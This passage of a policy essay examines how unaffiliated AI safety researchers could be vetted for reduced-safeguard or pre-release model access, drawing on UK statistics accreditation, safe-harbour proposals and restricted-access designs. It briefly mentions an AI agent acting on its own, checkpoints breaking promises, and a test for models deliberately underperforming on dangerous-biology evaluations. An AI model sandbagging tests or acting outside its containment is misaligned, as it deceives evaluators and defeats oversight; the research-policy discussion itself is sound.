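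*All of Us*, a US programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, built its own version of a passport. Researchers still need their institution to sign an agreement that covers them. Each researcher then verifies their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct. These checks replace much of the review of projects, so researchers can start new ones without asking a committee each time. They have to analyse individual records in the programme's online workspace and can't download them.

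A passport makes existing trust easier to transfer, but it doesn't help a person who has nobody to sign for them. It could help someone between jobs, because their training and past approvals would still be on record, as long as the database didn't also require a current post. The National Institutes of Health and ELIXIR, a European network for biological data, have built login services on the standard. These services are good evidence that signed claims work technically, but they don't show whether people with more visas misuse data less often.

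### Accredited researchers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom relies least on employers, although the data can be very sensitive. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits people to work with detailed government records, such as individual earnings, after officials have removed names and other direct identifiers. Applicants for full accreditation have to:

1. Have a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research.
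2. Complete a course on handling confidential data and pass its test.
3. Agree to appear on a public register.
4. Sign a declaration that they will follow the rules.

Full accreditation lasts five years. People who don't yet meet the first condition can apply for provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited researcher. None of the four conditions mentions an employer, so an independent AI safety researcher with a mathematics degree could qualify. A philosopher at a leading university might not meet the first condition, which tests whether people can do the work.

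Accredited researchers also need an independent panel to approve their project before they can access data. The project must be ethical and in the public interest, and the researcher must intend to publish the results. The statistics authority offers its own ethics self-assessment, which helps people who have no university ethics board. Approved researchers then work in a secure environment, where they can run analyses but can't copy records out. Staff check every table and chart before releasing it.

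An unaffiliated person is most likely to have trouble finding a place to access the data. Researchers can connect to the Office for National Statistics' secure service from an office or home if their organisation has an agreement covering its equipment and security. Someone without an organisation would probably need to travel to a secure room. Other secure environments can add their own conditions. For example, the UK Data Service's SecureLab has required an institution to sign its user agreement. An unaffiliated person can become accredited and could in principle complete a project, but would have to travel more and choose from less data.

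The law provides the deterrent that an employer might otherwise provide. Anyone who unlawfully discloses personal information from the scheme, employed or not, can go to prison for up to two years. A prison sentence is a more credible threat to an individual than an indemnity they couldn't afford to pay. But the authority's public register lists who has passed without recording how they behaved afterwards, so it can't show whether unaffiliated researchers are as careful as the rest.

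### Who vouches and who pays

The table compares the strictest common version of each system.

| System | What the check establishes | Who pays if it was wrong | What limits the harm | Can an unaffiliated person get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | The newcomer belongs in the field | The author, and slightly the endorser | Moderators and a monthly cap | Yes, with an endorser |
| EU non-public platform data | The researcher has a suitable organisation, project and security plan | The researcher loses access; the organisation may answer under data protection law | A secure environment, if the regulator requires one | Only as part of a team |
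| Controlled genetic data | The institution stands behind the researcher and project | The researcher and the institution | Limits on use, and sometimes an online workspace | Rarely |
| UK official statistics | The researcher is competent and trained | The researcher, who may go to prison | No copying of records, and checks on every output | Yes, though finding a place to work may be hard |

Only arXiv relies mainly on one person vouching for another, and this works because a bad paper does little damage. The penalty endorsers face is much too weak for a system where one mistake could be disastrous. A harsher penalty might not help much, since it would give endorsers even more reason to refuse strangers.

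The UK scheme can work without employers vouching for researchers because a dishonest researcher would have trouble getting records out of the secure environment. Institutional contracts alone are a weaker protection. UK Biobank had them, and its data still appeared for sale after unregistered people reportedly used colleagues' accounts. Checking employers couldn't have prevented that, but having staff check every output might have.

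### Confining a capability

These protections would be harder to copy for a model with reduced safeguards. A statistician usually wants an average or a trend, so staff can block any result that might identify someone, and the research doesn't suffer. A researcher testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous needs to read the explanation, and can remember it after leaving the secure room. Staff could withhold the answer until an expert had read it, but it can be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar output is dangerous, as Feldman and colleagues argued about new proteins.

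The possible harm is also harder to limit. Leaked tax records mainly hurt the people in them, and the authority knows who they are. Instructions for a cyberattack could hurt anyone, so a provider has more reason to worry about the first misuse. Unlike a dataset, an AI agent can also act by itself, as the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute showed, so a secure room for AI agents has to contain the model as well as the researcher.

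The analogy works better for a model's internals. Weights and training checkpoints are files, like a table of tax records. A provider could keep them on its own computers, let a researcher run approved analyses, and check the charts before releasing them. The study of o3's training mainly reported how often each checkpoint broke a promise, and a reviewer could check such figures for secrets fairly easily.

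Access to a model's internals is the highest level of access, but some projects that need it may be easier to supervise in a controlled workspace than open-ended conversation with a model whose safeguards have been removed. The workspace would have to restrict what researchers could run, because otherwise they could use the weights to ask the model anything.

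## Proposals for vetting AI researchers without relying on affiliation

Nobody can directly observe whether an applicant is trustworthy, so proposals for AI access take three approaches. The first is to judge researchers by what they do with a model, the second is to have an outside body choose who gets access, and the third is to restrict the access so that a dishonest researcher could do less harm.

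### Judging what researchers do

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their released models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

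The legal promise concerns two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer system without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted work. It is unclear how the first law applies to attacks on AI models, but the risk of a lawsuit may put off researchers who have no university lawyers. The promise wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges.

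In return, researchers would test only systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Good faith would depend on following these rules, and the company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had met that standard. In principle, an independent researcher who followed them would have the same protection as a professor.

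One case behind the proposal involved the artist Reid Southen, who helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. He is one of the proposal's 23 authors, and the only one listed without an institution.

But an affiliation test reappears in the appendix, where Longpre and colleagues sketch how the technical safe harbour could work. Researchers would register their plans in advance, along with evidence of their affiliation. If the company's monitoring flagged a registered account, staff would check three things:

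1. Does the account belong to a recognised academic or research institution?
2. Does the flagged behaviour fit the registered plan?
3. Is there evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules?

If a suspended researcher appealed, the company could also ask their university department whether it stood by the work. Southen might have failed the first check. A company could drop that check and keep the other two, which are about conduct. Without a department to contact, it could call a grantmaker or a referee instead.

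OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the word "academic" makes it unclear whether independent researchers qualify. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same people, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief relies on the 2024 review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what had changed since.

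An attacker could also register as a researcher to keep an account open for longer. This risk seems small, because the company could still suspend the account while it investigated, and the attacker would have access only to a model that anyone can use. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

The proposal has a more serious limitation for researchers who need special access, because a safe harbour keeps their accounts open but leaves the model's filters on, and it covers only released models. Judging conduct afterwards is reasonable when researchers have received nothing dangerous, but it is too late if they have already learned how to make a pathogen more harmful.

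### Letting an outside body choose

Longpre and colleagues also proposed that companies let universities, public bodies and nonprofits decide which researchers get access, which would stop companies from choosing their own critics. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, authorise people in its network to use them, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already tried something similar with data on its social media users, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

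They suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public programme that shares computing and AI tools with researchers, help choose these organisations. Their proposed partners included EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. An independent researcher might find EleutherAI more approachable than a university, but would still have to persuade someone to include them in a network.

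In their 2024 report, which the Mozilla Foundation supported, Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a single independent programme. It would vet researchers, hand out credits and arrange access to unreleased models and company documents. They considered several ways to run it:

- An existing public body, such as NAIRR or an AI safety institute, could take it on.
- AI companies could fund a new organisation.
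- A review board could recommend projects while the company kept the final decision, as an earlier Stanford proposal had suggested.
- A law could require companies to provide access, and a regulator could enforce it.

They thought a law might be necessary because companies had already shown some reluctance to work with the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's trouble getting models in September 2026 suggests they were right. Even if a voluntary board chooses researchers fairly, companies can still refuse to give them access.

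An outside body could also have the same preferences as the company it replaced. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI acknowledged its choice of outside testers for GPT-4 was biased towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many work at the same kinds of institutions. Even Harrington and Vermeulen, who worry about definitions that exclude legitimate researchers, suggest that people could qualify for a faster appeal by showing their affiliation with a research organisation.

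Making the outside body answer for misuse could strengthen these preferences. In the earlier screening example, admitting a group did more good than harm if the ratio of harm to benefit, *h*/*b*, was below (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share who would misuse access. Suppose the outside body bears a share *α* of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, and receives a share *β* of the benefit. Admitting the group is then in its own interest only if

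*h*/*b* < (*β*/*α*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the body bears half the harm and receives a tenth of the benefit, every break-even point falls to a fifth of its earlier value. For independents who pass the check, it falls from 186 to about 37, and for affiliated people who pass, from 756 to about 151. If a misuse did 100 times as much harm as a sound project did good, admitting both groups would do more good than harm. The body would still admit only the affiliated people, recreating the affiliation requirement without being prejudiced against anyone.

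The rates are invented, but the problem would arise whenever a gatekeeper takes more of the blame than the credit. Capping liability for bodies that follow an agreed vetting procedure would reduce *α*. Funding them partly based on the research they make possible would increase *β*.

### Leaving the choice with the company

Kembery and Reed would let companies keep deciding who gets access but require them to explain their decisions. Each company would publish a "Responsible Access Policy" built around a grid of access types and user groups. The company would test what each type of access allows people to do, estimate the goals and skills of each group, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

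The policy mentions research organisations, trusted evaluators, governments and the public. An independent researcher would presumably count as a member of the public, so a company could follow the policy and still give them nothing extra. The policy would need a separate category for vetted individuals.

Nardo was less hopeful about changing what companies do. The day after describing the model access gap, Nardo published a follow-up, *I can't think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access*. Nardo ranked ten ideas and thought none of them were great, mainly because a company could easily go back on its commitments.

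The first proposal listed was to persuade sympathetic employees, since outsiders had usually obtained special access through one employee or a small team. Like Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators, this approach favours people with contacts and is of little use to the company's critics.

The list also included a written access policy, with the warning that a company might choose rules it could defend in public over the rules it thought best. If a company has to explain why it accepted one stranger and rejected another, it is easier to point to a university job than to defend a judgment about character. A published policy could therefore make affiliation matter more, unless it specified how someone without an institution could qualify.

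Another idea was a new organisation to negotiate with companies on behalf of many independent researchers. It would know each company's rules and whom to contact there. Unlike the body that Harrington and Vermeulen proposed, it would have no power to decide who gets access. It would need skilled staff who could be doing other useful work.

### Making access safer

Hurel and colleagues focused on how a company can give outsiders access without losing control of its model. They drew on 39 experts, mostly through three workshops in late 2025, to produce a grid that rates the security risks of each type of access as low, medium or high. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest. Querying a model was among the least risky overall, though even a customer can try to copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers.

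The grid is less useful for reduced-safeguard access because it has no separate category for querying a helpful-only model. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. Google supported the project, and the developers' interest in protecting their models may have influenced its focus on theft and leaks.

The table considers whether one person could meet some of the framework's main controls.

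| Control | Could someone working alone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Physical security keys and credentials that expire | Yes |
| Logging and review of sessions | Yes, if the provider does the reviewing |
| Security screening of staff | Yes, if someone pays for a background check |
| Assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins | Hard on a home computer, but easier in a workspace that the provider manages |
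| Notifying the developer of a breach | They can promise to, but have no colleagues who might notice one |
| Procedures for removing people who leave | A fixed end date would do much the same |

One person could therefore meet most of these controls if the provider supplied and monitored the workspace. That would shift much of the cost from the researcher to the provider, though Hurel and colleagues don't estimate the amount. A provider might accept the cost for an organisation whose staff will run dozens of evaluations but not for someone with a single project.

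Another method gives researchers no direct access to the model. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal by Trask and colleagues in which a researcher writes a test using a mock model and mock data. The developer then runs the test on the real system, and the researcher downloads the results. This resembles the way the UK lets researchers analyse tax records without taking copies.

The researcher then has to trust the developer, who could see the questions and train the next model to do well on them. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, has run a pilot with Google to address this problem. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

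Hiding prompts from the provider protects the evaluator but also makes misuse harder to notice. A provider that can't read the prompts sent to a model that lacks safeguards has more reason to worry about who is sending them. Hidden prompts would suit an independent researcher best where the provider also limits the output the researcher receives, for example by releasing only scores.

When a company is unsure how a group would behave, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period on a closely monitored interface. This could help independent researchers with no record of handling sensitive models. They could begin with mildly sensitive tasks and earn more freedom after several months without a problem. The trial would be better at identifying careless people than malicious ones, because a patient attacker could behave well while it lasted.

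### One applicant, three requests

To see how these mechanisms would work together, suppose Lena has a $40,000 grant for six months, two published papers and no host organisation. She wants to know whether AI models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous biology knowledge. She asks for credits to develop her method on harmless questions, then for access to a model without biology filters, and finally for access to an unreleased model, so that her results could affect the decision to release it.

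| Request | Safe harbour | Outside body | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in credits | Protects her account but provides no money | Works if the review is cheap | Works with a spending limit |
| A model without biology filters | The filters stay on | Possible, but the body has reason to refuse | Works if she needs only scores |
| An unreleased model | Does not apply | Needs early approval and a willing company | Possible, if the company makes time for it |

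Credits are the easiest request to handle. For a researcher with a $40,000 grant, $1,000 in credits would be 2.5% of the grant, so she could buy them herself. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, one hour of checking would cost a tenth as much as the credits, so an outside body should do little more than confirm her identity and look up her papers. A spending limit would cap the loss from fraud or theft at $1,000, so liability would hardly matter. If too many people qualified, the body could hold a lottery.

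Access to the model without filters requires a proper review. Suppose verifying Lena's identity, reading her work, calling referees and examining her security plan takes 15 hours and costs $1,500. If 25 independent researchers need this access, reviewing them all would cost $37,500, which a grantmaker could afford. But if 2,000 people applied, reviewing them all would cost $3 million. The body would need a quick way to shorten the list, and could easily end up screening for institutional email addresses.

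The vetting body could charge applicants instead. The fee would take almost 4% of Lena's grant, whereas a professor's department might pay it. Liability is harder to solve. If Lena caused serious harm, a court could recover little from her, so the body would probably take the blame for approving her. The formula predicts that it would reject her in this situation, even if her check went well.

An independent researcher has the best chance of getting access if she doesn't see the model's answers. She could write several hundred multiple-choice questions and ask the model each one twice, once normally and once with a warning that a high score would delay its release. The provider would run her code and return only the average score for each version. A much lower score with the warning would suggest that the model was deliberately underperforming. She wouldn't read anything dangerous, and she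 couldn't use the test to find out which answers were right.

The provider would have to pay an engineer to inspect and run a researcher's code, and would still have to decide whose code to run. The method also would not work for projects that require someone to read the model's answers.

For the unreleased model, the main difficulty is time. Some outside evaluators have had only a week with a model before its release, so even a two-week review of Lena's application would finish too late. An outside body could approve her in advance for several years, as the UK does for users of official statistics, but that body could not make the company give her access to the model.

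New audit laws may not help Lena either. According to MINT, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. The requirement should create work for auditing organisations, but it gives her no right to test anything unless one of them hires her.

Lena could still ask a company to run her code on the unreleased model, but its engineers would be busy just before a release and would probably give priority to an established evaluator or a government institute. It might be more realistic for her to give her test to one of those evaluators, which could run it with the access it already has. Nobody would then need to vet her as a user of the model. But the evaluator would have to find her question interesting, and she couldn't investigate a strange result herself.
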